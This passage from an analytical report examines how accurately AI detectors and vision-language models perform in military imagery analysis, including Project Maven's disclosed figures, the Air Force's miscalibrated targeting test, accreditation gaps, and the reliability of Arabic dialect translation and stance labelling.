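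Some of the highest published scores also depend on extra computing. *Strip R-CNN* (2025) reports 80.1 per cent on the first version of DOTA with a single pass over each image. Training and testing at several image sizes raised this to 82.3 per cent, and combining the output with that of a second detector raised it to 82.8 per cent, a record at the time. For an agency that searches a whole region every day and may not be willing to pay for the extra computing, the 80.1 per cent score is more relevant.

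Image recognition systems still do worst on tiny objects. In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim a record mAP of 35.7 per cent on AI-TOD-v2, a benchmark of tiny objects in aerial images, and cite 30.2 and 32.1 per cent for two earlier methods. They also report that one detector that emphasised local detail to find tiny objects lost 4.2 points on medium-sized ones. An engineer who tunes a system to find motorcycles may therefore make it worse at finding lorries, and would not notice unless the test reported results for both.

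A software setting can cause misses. Zhao and colleagues compare detectors on a drone image that contains 333 objects, with a limit of 300 boxes per image, so even a perfect detector would miss 33. Such limits save time and are harmless in most scenes, but in a crowded vehicle park they cap the count, and an analyst looking at a screen full of boxes may not notice.

### When the place, season or sensor changes

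The clean way to measure distribution shift is to train a detector on images from one set of conditions and test it on two sets, one like the training images and one that differs in a single respect. If a detector trained on summer images finds 80 per cent of trucks in new summer images and 50 per cent in winter images of the same roads, the season explains the difference. The main benchmark results do not follow this design, so drawing conclusions about shift from them takes some care.

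The best detector that Ding and colleagues tested had an average score across classes of 65.0 per cent on the second version of DOTA and 52.8 per cent on the third. The third version added airports and helipads, but without those two classes the average would still have been only about 55 per cent. The other ten points of the drop must come from the new images, which differ from the old in sensor, resolution and how sparsely objects are scattered. The score for planes, one of the easier classes in most tests, fell from 88 per cent on the first version to 72 per cent on the third.

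But this doesn't measure shift alone, because the team trained the detector on each version before testing it on that version. The detector still did worse after training on images from the new sources, so harder images probably explain much of the loss. A detector trained only on the old images would presumably have lost more, though these results can't show how much.

The Google Earth images in DOTA range in resolution from 0.1 to 4.5 metres per pixel. An eight-metre truck would be 80 pixels long in the sharpest images and less than two in the coarsest, where no detector could recognise it. Only 30 per cent of the images in the third version have a recorded resolution. Researchers would have to estimate it for the rest before they could work out how errors increase as resolution gets coarser.

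Lam and colleagues found a related sensitivity to scale. They trained one copy of their detector on pieces of 300 by 300 pixels and another on pieces of several sizes, then tested both on the same images. The first scored 14.6 per cent and the second 25.9 per cent. The score for construction sites, which are often too big for one small piece, rose from 2 to 17 per cent. They also tried to prepare a third copy for varied conditions by adding blurred, rotated and noisy versions of the training images. It scored 15.5 per cent, although they thought that it would have improved with more than seven days of training. Adding altered images is a common remedy for distribution shift, but it takes training time and may not improve results quickly.

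Lam and colleagues chose images for xView that vary in season, viewing angle and place, but they did not measure how these conditions affect detection. Some images include snow or cloud, some show objects at a slant instead of from directly overhead, and the collection covers several continents. The results are broken down by class of object, not by any of these conditions. Lam and colleagues note that the next hurricane or earthquake will probably strike somewhere without labelled images, and they call for better ways of adapting detectors to new areas. The next war will probably also break out somewhere without labelled images.

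The US intelligence research agency IARPA released Functional Map of the World, a collection of about a million images from more than 200 countries. The images show places in 63 categories of land use, often at several dates, so researchers can hold back a region or a period for testing. The collection has no vehicle classes, so a result from it would concern the recognition of buildings and sites. It would not show whether a detector that confuses two kinds of building in an unfamiliar country would also confuse two kinds of truck.

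### Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. An analyst can ask it how many aircraft are parked on an apron without first training a detector for them. This is convenient but introduces new kinds of error, because the model can describe things that are not in the picture.

*RRS-10K* (2026) tests vision-language models on overhead images of rare scenes. The best at counting, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, was right 63.5 per cent of the time. A far smaller model from the same family scored 62.5 per cent, so the extra size made little difference. Models did better when asked whether an object was present. GPT-5.4 scored 85.7 per cent and Gemini-3-Flash 85.9 per cent, while LLaVA-v1.6, an older and much smaller open model, scored 86.8 per cent.

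A model that is right 86 per cent of the time might help an analyst examine a particular image, but it would be a very poor tool for searching a province. If the object appeared in one image tile in 1,000, and the model was wrong equally often whether or not the object was present, fewer than one in a hundred of its detections would be correct.

Finding the object within the image is harder still. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that when commercial models are asked to draw a box around something described in words, their boxes typically average less than 15 per cent overlap with the correct one. A box of the right size that is off by half its width in both directions has an overlap of about 14 per cent. Models trained on overhead images do much better. When an overlap of at least 75 per cent was required, the paper's own model placed 68.2 per cent of its boxes correctly on one benchmark, compared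 with 35.5 per cent for an earlier specialist model and 25.3 per cent for a general one. A commercial model may therefore name the right object but put the box on the wrong building, a serious error if someone copies the coordinates into another system.

A model can also choose the right answer but give an explanation that the image doesn't support. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) presents three sizes of a model designed to base its answers on visible evidence. In one of its examples, all three chose the correct location, but some of their explanations contained interpretations that nobody could verify from the image. These answers would still get full marks for accuracy. In an intelligence report, the explanation might be the part that people remember, such as a claim that the trucks in a yard are "preparing to move". *RSHallu* (2026) offers a way to measure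 invented content in models for overhead images, and *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) offers a way to reduce it without retraining the models.

Experiments with simpler pictures help to explain the counting errors. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on pictures of one to twenty plain shapes on a white background. When the shapes were all of one kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash counted them correctly 58 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 44 per cent. With three kinds in the same picture, the figures fell to 30 and 23 per cent. Most errors were small, and Gemini's answers on pictures with one kind of shape were off by 4 per cent on average. An error of that size hardly matters when counting 200 cars in a car park, but reporting five launchers instead of six could leave a commander unaware of one.

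*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying cause. The models tested appear to have recognised familiar subjects and recalled facts about them instead of counting what was in the picture. The researchers gave five models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs or a chessboard with a piece missing. All five models were right every time on the original pictures. On the altered ones, their counts were right only 17 per cent of the time on average, and 1 per cent of the time for the birds. About three quarters of the answers matched what is normally true of the subject, such as two legs for a bird.

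The background contributed to the mistake, since accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues removed it. On part of the test, letting the models reason for longer improved accuracy to about 40 per cent, but reasoning beyond that point was associated with worse answers.

None of these pictures was a satellite image, and newer models may well do better. But the fault would be serious in intelligence work, because analysts are often looking for departures from the usual pattern. If a model has learned from its training data that a type of battery has six launchers, it might report six even after one has left. Busy readers are also least likely to check a vehicle count that matches the textbook number.

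*GroundCount* (2026) proposes combining vision-language models with object detection to reduce counting errors in ordinary images. With overhead images, this would let an analyst check the boxes drawn around detected objects, but the detector's weaknesses, including its trouble with small and crowded vehicles, would affect the count.

### Patterns, decoys and fabricated images

The images discussed so far were difficult by accident, but an enemy can also try to make images misleading. One method is the adversarial pattern, a printed design computed to disrupt a particular detector. It looks to a person like a patch of odd colours on a vehicle, but it can lower the detector's score for the vehicle below the threshold, so that no box appears, or cause the detector to give the vehicle the wrong label.

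*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) examines adversarial patches against detectors of objects seen from above, using xView as one source of training images. According to the paper, a detector trained on xView should do well at very high altitude but probably not at close range. A patch that defeats a detector at one distance may therefore have little effect at the other, and the detector may fail at close range even without an attack.

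A car roof 1.5 metres wide and 2 metres long covers about 35 pixels in a satellite image at 0.3 metres per pixel, but more than 3,000 in a drone image at 3 centimetres per pixel. Fine detail in a printed design can survive in the drone image, while the satellite image blends it into a few dozen coloured squares. A successful test from a low-flying drone is therefore weak evidence about satellites. The design also has to work in changing light, from different angles and after rain and dust have dulled the print.

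An army in the field rarely knows which model the other side uses or when its engineers last retrained it, whereas laboratory researchers know which detector they are attacking and can measure its score after each attempt. A radar image of the same vehicle would also not show the pattern's colours. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. Hiding one launcher in five may justify the cost of printing the pattern, and the defender will have trouble telling those misses from ordinary ones.

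Decoys, by contrast, exploit the same features that make a detector useful. A detector learns what an aircraft looks like from above, and an inflatable or wooden decoy is built to look like that. The label "airplane" then describes the decoy's appearance correctly but is wrong about what aircraft the enemy has. An outline painted on the tarmac can fool a detector in the same way and costs less, but it has no height and casts no shadow, which another angle or a radar image can reveal.

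The large benchmarks cannot measure how often decoys fool detectors. None of the 60 classes in xView or the 18 in DOTA is for decoys, and the workers labelled what they saw in the image. If a worker had mistaken a decoy aircraft for a real one, the benchmark would count the same mistake by a detector as correct. A proper test would need images of a site where someone on the ground knew which aircraft were real. It would also need a separate score for decoys, because errors on a few dozen of them would barely change an average over thousands of real aircraft.

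Vision-language models may also miss a single exception to a pattern. In one part of their study, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which every cell but one followed a pattern, and asked models about the odd cell. The models often answered as if it followed the pattern too. A single decoy in a row of real aircraft, or a single real aircraft in a row of decoys, is a similar situation, but only a test with real overhead images would show whether the models fail there too.

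Someone can fake a satellite image without changing anything on the ground, by adding a crater to a picture of a runway, removing a ship from a picture of a harbour, or generating a whole scene. A detector trained to find objects cannot judge whether a picture is genuine. If a false ship looks like a ship, the detector should mark it, and the usual scoring rules would count that as a success.

The risk from false images depends heavily on how an agency obtains its images. An agency that receives pictures directly from its own satellites has a record of where and when the sensor took them. Open-source monitoring often starts with a cropped screenshot on social media, without the original file or the name of the satellite. Comparing a suspicious picture with another provider's image of the same place, taken at about the same time, is a much stronger check than examining the picture again. Cloud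 cover or the lack of another satellite pass may make this comparison impossible for a day or two, when a false image of a damaged base can do the most harm.

Vo and colleagues found that the vision-language models they tested mostly overlooked altered details in pictures of animals and logos. They made the pictures with commercial image generators and rejected the poor ones by hand. Writing the subject's name on the picture reduced accuracy by a further two to six points. Satellite images that circulate online usually carry captions, arrows and place names, any of which could influence a model in the same way. An analyst who asks a model what a captioned image shows should therefore not treat the model's agreement with the caption as independent confirmation.

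## What armed forces have disclosed about image recognition

Benchmark scores do not measure how well the detectors that soldiers use perform in the field. Armed forces have disclosed a few field performance figures, nearly all of them American and most about Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System. The figures come from speeches, interviews and press reports. The tests behind them are unpublished, so it takes some work to establish what each figure measured.

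### From drone video to target nomination

Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, launched Project Maven in April 2017. Its first task was to develop software for analysts who had more drone video than they could watch, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. By December a team of twelve had a version working in the field. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes how the software drew boxes around people, cars and buildings in video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Another program, Minotaur, worked out each object's coordinates and put it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. The software was meant to save analysts' time, but labelled objects with coordinates are also the starting point for choosing targets.

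Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Google, an early supplier, decided against renewing its contract after employees protested. Palantir became the main contractor, and its prototype for showing Maven's detections alongside other data grew into the Maven Smart System. In an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to bypass the intelligence organisations and deliver AI straight to the people who run operations, even though he was an intelligence officer himself. The move from analysis towards targeting was therefore at least partly planned.

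The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. In an exercise that summer, software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to a Bloomberg article excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Two years later the corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine. Kraus reports that it passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, and that it called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. Ukrainian crews could fire at these points, although the phrase would suit leads for an analyst to follow up.

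The name Maven now covers both a set of detectors and a platform, the Maven Smart System. In 2022 the Pentagon gave NGA the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a memo of March 2026 moved all oversight of the platform to that office. An announcement in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) lists the platform among the programmes that the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office supports. A claim about the platform's speed does not measure the detectors' errors, and a test of NGA's detectors covers only part of what the platform shows, since the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

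ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the platform is expanding into logistics, readiness and budgeting. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command can now use it. The number of users had doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to about 100,000 by September, according to the official Harper quotes. At least half of the September users therefore had less than nine months' experience with it.

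### What the accuracy figures measured

Maven's earliest public accuracy figures come from the ScanEagle trial, where the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and around 80 per cent after about eight days and six software updates. Nobody explained whether these figures measured precision, recall or something else.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained why the software needed so many updates. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, then deployed it in a place that looked different. His examples of the differences were more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, and he said they made it important to refine the software in the first five days of a deployment. The 80 per cent therefore applies to one place after a week of tuning, and accuracy might have dropped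 again if a unit moved the drone elsewhere. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80 per cent as the software's accuracy rate and left out the 60 per cent.

Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, gives a much less favourable account of the first deployment, which the book places in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it sometimes useful, but more than half of its detections were wrong. This need not contradict the 80 per cent figure. Software that found 80 of 100 real objects but also drew 100 boxes around bushes and shadows would have a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. The published details do not show whether this happened.

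In 2023 Mark Munsell, who directed the NGA office in charge of Maven, said publicly that the technology was "not good enough" (Via Satellite, 2023). Some experts were calling for a pause in AI development, and Munsell argued that NGA should press on because its detectors still needed to improve. He said military commanders expected the software to identify every object correctly and locate it to within two metres, so that they could aim precision weapons at it. Sorting images does not require such precise locations. No human analyst identifies every object correctly either, so his remark does not show how far Maven fell short. Munsell said its detection performance was classified.

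The most widely quoted comparison comes from the same 2024 Bloomberg article as the story of the tank. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions. Much of its training data showed deserts, which would help to explain the drop elsewhere. These figures, which may be recall rates though that is a guess, are usually quoted without the number of images, the threshold or the number of false alarms.

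If Maven detects 60 per cent of objects and an analyst detects 84 per cent, the effect on the finished analysis depends on how they divide the work. If the analyst looks only at what Maven flags and recognises 84 per cent of the real objects there, together they find about 50 per cent of all objects, compared with 84 per cent for the analyst alone. If the analyst searches the whole image and then checks Maven's boxes as well, an object is overlooked only when both miss it. They would find about 94 per cent if their misses were independent, but the real figure would be lower because some objects, such as a tank under trees, are hard for both to see. The two detection rates therefore can't show whether Maven would make an office's analysis much worse or somewhat better.

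No published figure has replaced these. NGA says on its AI page that Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no numbers and does not specify the objects or conditions. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no error rate either. heise online's *Palantir* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to give soldiers systems that succeed about 80 per cent of the time and then improve them. That is a goal for new systems, not a measurement of Maven. Public detectors have improved since 2024, and Maven's probably have too, so the 60 per cent is best treated as a historical figure.

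### The Air Force test of 2021

The disclosure that explains most about how a detector fails came in 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with one sensor's angled view of a single surface-to-surface missile. A second sensor then supplied views of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

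The low accuracy is a case of distribution shift. A missile's height and profile are visible from the side, but from above it looks like a narrow strip that could be a pipe or a trailer. A program trained only on oblique views may rely on features that can't be seen from overhead. Missiles close together are harder to detect, because the program may merge them or draw a box around only part of each.

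The program's high confidence is a failure of calibration, which is a separate fault from its low accuracy. If its confidence had also fallen to 25 per cent, it would still have detected poorly, but analysts would have been warned. Instead, an office that accepted only detections with scores above 0.85 could have accepted most of the program's detections, and about three in four of those accepted would have been wrong.

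The way many classifiers compute confidence makes this easy to understand. The classifier gives each possible label a raw score and converts the gaps between the scores into percentages. With two labels, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Nothing in the formula measures whether the image resembles the ones the classifier learned from. An unfamiliar view that happens to produce a gap of 2.2 gets the same 90 per cent as a familiar one. Whether the Air Force program worked this way is not public.

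The faults also need different remedies. Training on overhead images should improve the accuracy. Engineers correct the confidence scores by comparing them with results on labelled images and adjusting them to match. But if the engineers had only oblique images for this comparison, the scores might have seemed to need no adjustment.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whose work the article cites, says such programs are brittle because their training data has too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A company building driverless cars can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every side is much harder. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with artificially generated images. These help if they reproduce what the sensor will record, which is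 hard to check without real images of the same kind.

The Air Force never published the number of images, the type of program, the threshold or the accuracy on the original view, which the article describes only as good. Without these details, it is unclear how far the test's results generalise. The 25 per cent could be the share of alarms that were correct or the share of missiles that the program found. The 90 per cent could be an average of the program's scores or an overall estimate of its own success. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in performance was due to the angle.

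A change in the base rate could also have contributed. Under the rule Elkan proved for correcting probabilities, a well-calibrated score of 90 per cent falls to 25 per cent when the odds of a target fall to one twenty-seventh of their previous level. Images with several missiles don't suggest that targets had become rarer, but knowing the make-up of the test set would settle the question. Simpson's remarks are good evidence that a program can fail in this way with no outward sign, but they don't show how often deployed detectors do.

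### More images and more targets

Officials disclose speed and volume much more readily than accuracy. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly NGA's models reached a conclusion, and reported that their delay had fallen by 80 per cent. That figure does not measure whether the conclusions were correct. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he introduced the same figure with the words "at the unclassified level", which suggests that other, secret measures exist.

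Even as a measure of speed, the 80 per cent figure is narrower than it sounds. In his speech, Whitworth defined the delay as the time the models take to process an image. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* describes it as the time between an object's appearance and its detection, which could include waiting for a satellite to pass. If the models took ten seconds of an hour-long process, cutting that time by 80 per cent would save eight seconds.

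Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. A gain of that size could hide a fall in recall from 84 to 60 per cent, the two rates in the Bloomberg comparison. Suppose a team used to review 1,000 images with one launcher in each and found 84 per cent of the launchers, or 840. If it now reviews 1,400 similar images and finds only 60 per cent, it still finds 840. Nobody has shown that recall at NGA fell in this way.

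Other claims concern the staff and time needed to choose targets. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, according to which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Whitworth said that in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. Exercises can test accuracy as well as speed, because the organisers can place real and false targets and count the mistakes. If anyone counted mistakes in these exercises, the results are not public. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps developed the platform, omits details of its use because the system is operational.

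Whitworth also mentioned an Army goal of a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or less if anyone had other duties. According to a later Tom's Hardware report, Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven can generate a thousand targeting recommendations an hour. That figure counts recommendations rather than decisions, and software can produce them at that rate whether or not anyone has time to judge them.

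The largest figure is 5,000 targets a day, which the system could process after its developers added language models, up from about 1,000 before. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) attributes these numbers to Manson. According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both reports may go back to the same official, since five times 1,000 is 5,000, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

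"Processing" a target can also mean several things, from displaying it to preparing a strike. According to Harper, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, far below the claimed capacity. Manson cautioned in the interview with Hendrix that even the thousand strikes in the first 24 hours were not necessarily the result of AI. Military planners can prepare a list of fixed targets long before a war.

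Without an error rate, none of these figures shows whether the system chooses targets well. If 5 per cent of targets were wrong, a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day would increase the number of wrong ones from 50 to 250. To keep the number at 50, the error rate would have to fall to 1 per cent. The same staff would also have a fifth of the time to check each target. GZERO Media reports that an army targeter who was sceptical at first ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the system had flagged each target. One targeter's account can't show how common this habit is, but it describes a way of reaching high volumes that throughput figures wouldn't reveal.

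### The officials' case for the tools

The officials' best argument is that without software, nobody would often look at the images at all. According to CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. A detector that finds 60 per cent of launchers in images that would otherwise go unseen is a large improvement. This argument is persuasive for sorting images but much less so for nominating targets, because software could put someone's house on a target list when leaving the image unreviewed would not.

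The task is also hard for people. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite's field of view, while a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at an automated border gate, a share 4,000 times larger. The object's owner may also be trying to hide it. Software doesn't get tired of looking, and Kraus describes an early raid in which an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The story doesn't show how often the algorithm reported people who weren't there.

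Some of Maven's supporters also say that it would save civilians. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the project's team later wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video. That could be true if the crew missed people whom a detector would have marked, but a box labelled "person" or "car" would not have told them whether the driver was an enemy. Another team member told Manson that a machine "can't be worse than a human" at avoiding fire on friendly forces. If the Bloomberg figures are for comparable tasks, a machine can be worse than a human at identifying objects. Kraus also mentions the opposing worry that a faster process leads commanders to order more strikes, so civilian deaths could rise even if each strike were more accurate.

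Whitworth told Defense One that analysts always look for corroboration before they treat an identification as certain. NGA is testing models that combine images with text and other data, and he expects them to make identifications more complete. Independent sources reduce errors considerably, but a model that merges them may give the analyst a single answer. The analyst would then need a way to see whether the image and the text had disagreed.

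Stanley's preference for releasing a system at 80 per cent and improving it with "very aggressive" feedback from soldiers also has some merit. The ScanEagle trial suggests that developers learn things in the field that they cannot learn from archived video. The approach works best where soldiers see the errors and the errors do little harm. Soldiers can easily report that the software has drawn a box around a goat, but they are much less likely to report a launcher that it missed. If the system nominates targets, people may be harmed before the feedback arrives.

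### Accreditation, testing and audits

In 2024, NGA began AGAIM, a pilot programme to accredit AI models for analysing imagery. It covers both computer-vision and generative models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports Whitworth's reasoning that a correct strike depends on positive identification, and that a bad model could leave the nation having to apologise. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) reports that Whitworth also linked the standards to following the law, since NGA's analysis often supports targeting. The labelling contract, worth about 700 million dollars, should also help with testing, which needs labelled images too.

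NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of the methods and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures. This is useful because a careless test can make any detector look good, but NGA's announcement sets no maximum error rate. In principle, a model with a recall of 60 per cent and another with 90 per cent could both pass if their developers had tested them properly and reported the results honestly. A commander would still need those results to decide whether either model was good enough for a particular job.

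By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one in use in NGA Maven and one from another intelligence agency. It had also set criteria for a model card, a document that normally describes a model's training, tests and intended uses. Whitworth promised to keep the process swift, unlike the lengthy approvals that government software usually needs. NGA also manages the development of Maven's computer-vision models, so when it accredited the Maven model it was in effect approving its own work. Such self-review is common in internal quality control, but it makes an outside check more important.

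The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does not report to the programmes it examines. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluations of weapons and other military systems. The office has lost half its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a US policy institute cited by Tom's Hardware.

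GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended since 2022 that the Pentagon revise its testing policies to suit iterative development, in which engineers release a system early and keep changing it. The recommendation covers weapon systems in general, but the problem particularly affects AI. Maven's software was updated six times in about eight days during its first deployment, so a test of the original version would not have covered the version in use a week later. An update that improves average performance can also make the software worse at recognising one kind of vehicle.

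The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven, but its report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. The report's public entry lists one recommendation, which remains open. The recommendation is also classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned accuracy, contracts or computer security.

Neither NGA's announcement nor Whitworth's public accounts of the programme contain a rule that a model must pass a new test when its use changes, though a classified rule may exist. Such a rule would matter because a model's use can change without anyone altering the model, as when a unit takes a detector to another region or a targeting cell starts using detections that an office made for sorting. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that errors are likely to appear, perhaps more often and with worse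 consequences, when AI moves into a new area such as war. It adds that the Pentagon lacks the analytical tools to assure accuracy in the field.

NGA's plans would make any such rule harder to apply. NGA describes a trial of GAMBLER, its tool for training new models in the field, with the 18th Airborne Corps. The team built models in real time and distributed detections to several systems. A central review could hardly keep pace with models built that quickly. Maven's next task is to warn of anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place. A model that scores well at finding trucks may not be able to do this, because it also needs information about where trucks normally are.

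A retest can be quick when the failure is large. Suppose the Air Force had tested its program on 20 labelled overhead images. The program's confidence implied 90 per cent accuracy, or about 18 correct answers. At its actual accuracy, it would have got about five right. A program that was 90 per cent accurate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring that low. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent would take closer to a hundred images. Checking that false alarms on empty ground remain below one in a thousand would take several thousand images from the region where the soldiers meant to use the program.

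## Laboratory tests of automated text and propaganda analysis

An image detector's report of a launcher can in principle be checked against what was there, but text often has no comparable fact to check. Whether a post mocks a government or only complains about it is a matter of judgement, so researchers have several people label each post and usually treat the majority's answer as correct. A model's score then measures how often its labels match theirs, and the score is less meaningful if the people disagree with one another.

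None of the tests below used a military system, but their tasks are close to those of military open-source monitoring. Most of the tests use Arabic or Persian posts or news about wars.

### How far people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

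Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two people who each label 10 per cent of posts as hostile would agree on 82 per cent of posts even if they labelled at random, because both would call most posts harmless. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is only 0.44.

For *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled each of 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year, and a fourth settled disputes. All three agreed in 80 per cent of cases on whether a tweet was sarcastic, but kappa was only 0.53. They all agreed on the author's stance in 63 per cent of cases (kappa 0.56) and on the emotional tone in 54 per cent (kappa 0.49). About two thirds of the disputes over stance were about whether the tweet took a side at all.

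Disagreement on this scale limits the score a model can reasonably reach. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three people judged whether each of 6,731 Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments was sexist, and they split two to one on 34 per cent. One labeller is in the minority in every split, so the average labeller matches the majority on about 89 per cent of comments. A model with that score would agree with the majority as often as the average labeller does. A much higher score might only mean that the model had learned the habits of those three labellers.

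### Translation and dialect

Arabic news is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, but people often post in dialects that differ from it and from each other and have no standard spelling. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested language models on standard Arabic and 15 dialects. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. A score below 10 out of 100 usually means that the translation is unusable. When prompted for Arabic with no dialect specified, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 6.0 against the Egyptian translations. When prompted for Egyptian Arabic, it scored 23.6. For Tunisian, it scored only 7.6 even with the dialect specified.

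These scores understate the models' quality, because a good translation can use different words or spellings from the reference. In a manual check of 100 Egyptian sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 out of 100 for accuracy. EuroLLM-9B, a smaller open model, scored 93 for accuracy but 36 for dialect, so it mostly conveyed the right meaning but in the wrong dialect.

Monitoring mostly needs translation from dialect into English, which most of the models did well. Jais-2-70B, which specialises in Arabic, scored best on every test set. These results are encouraging, but the manual check covered only translation into Egyptian Arabic, and Jon and colleagues could not find out whether the models had already seen the test sentences in training.

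Fluent translations can also add information. English often leaves a person's sex open where Arabic grammar requires a choice, and most of the models in the manual check used the masculine. Persian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating into English may have to guess, and an analyst who reads "he drove the truck" cannot tell that it did. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of invented content, reports that translations are more likely to gain new meanings when the input is ambiguous or the model was trained on little text in the language.

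Software that uses dialect to guess where an author comes from is tested against less reliable labels. In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025), three Jordanians and three Saudis judged whether 1,120 sentences were valid in their own country's dialect. Each group was unanimous on only 73 per cent of the sentences. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models on exam questions in five dialects and found substantial differences in performance between dialects, so a good result in Egyptian is weak evidence of a good result in Moroccan.

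### Tone and allegiance

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a post, and stance is whether its author is for or against something. Monitoring tools often report sentiment, but a commander usually wants to know about stance. In a tweet collected by Albalawi and colleagues, a man wrote that he was proud to drive his mother, wife and daughter, and urged women not to give in to slogans. The labellers marked the tweet as positive in tone and opposed to women driving. Another tweet complained bitterly about a botched Egyptian electric-car project because its author wanted the car built. A sentiment tool could label the tone of both tweets correctly, but anyone who read those labels as support or opposition would get both stances wrong.

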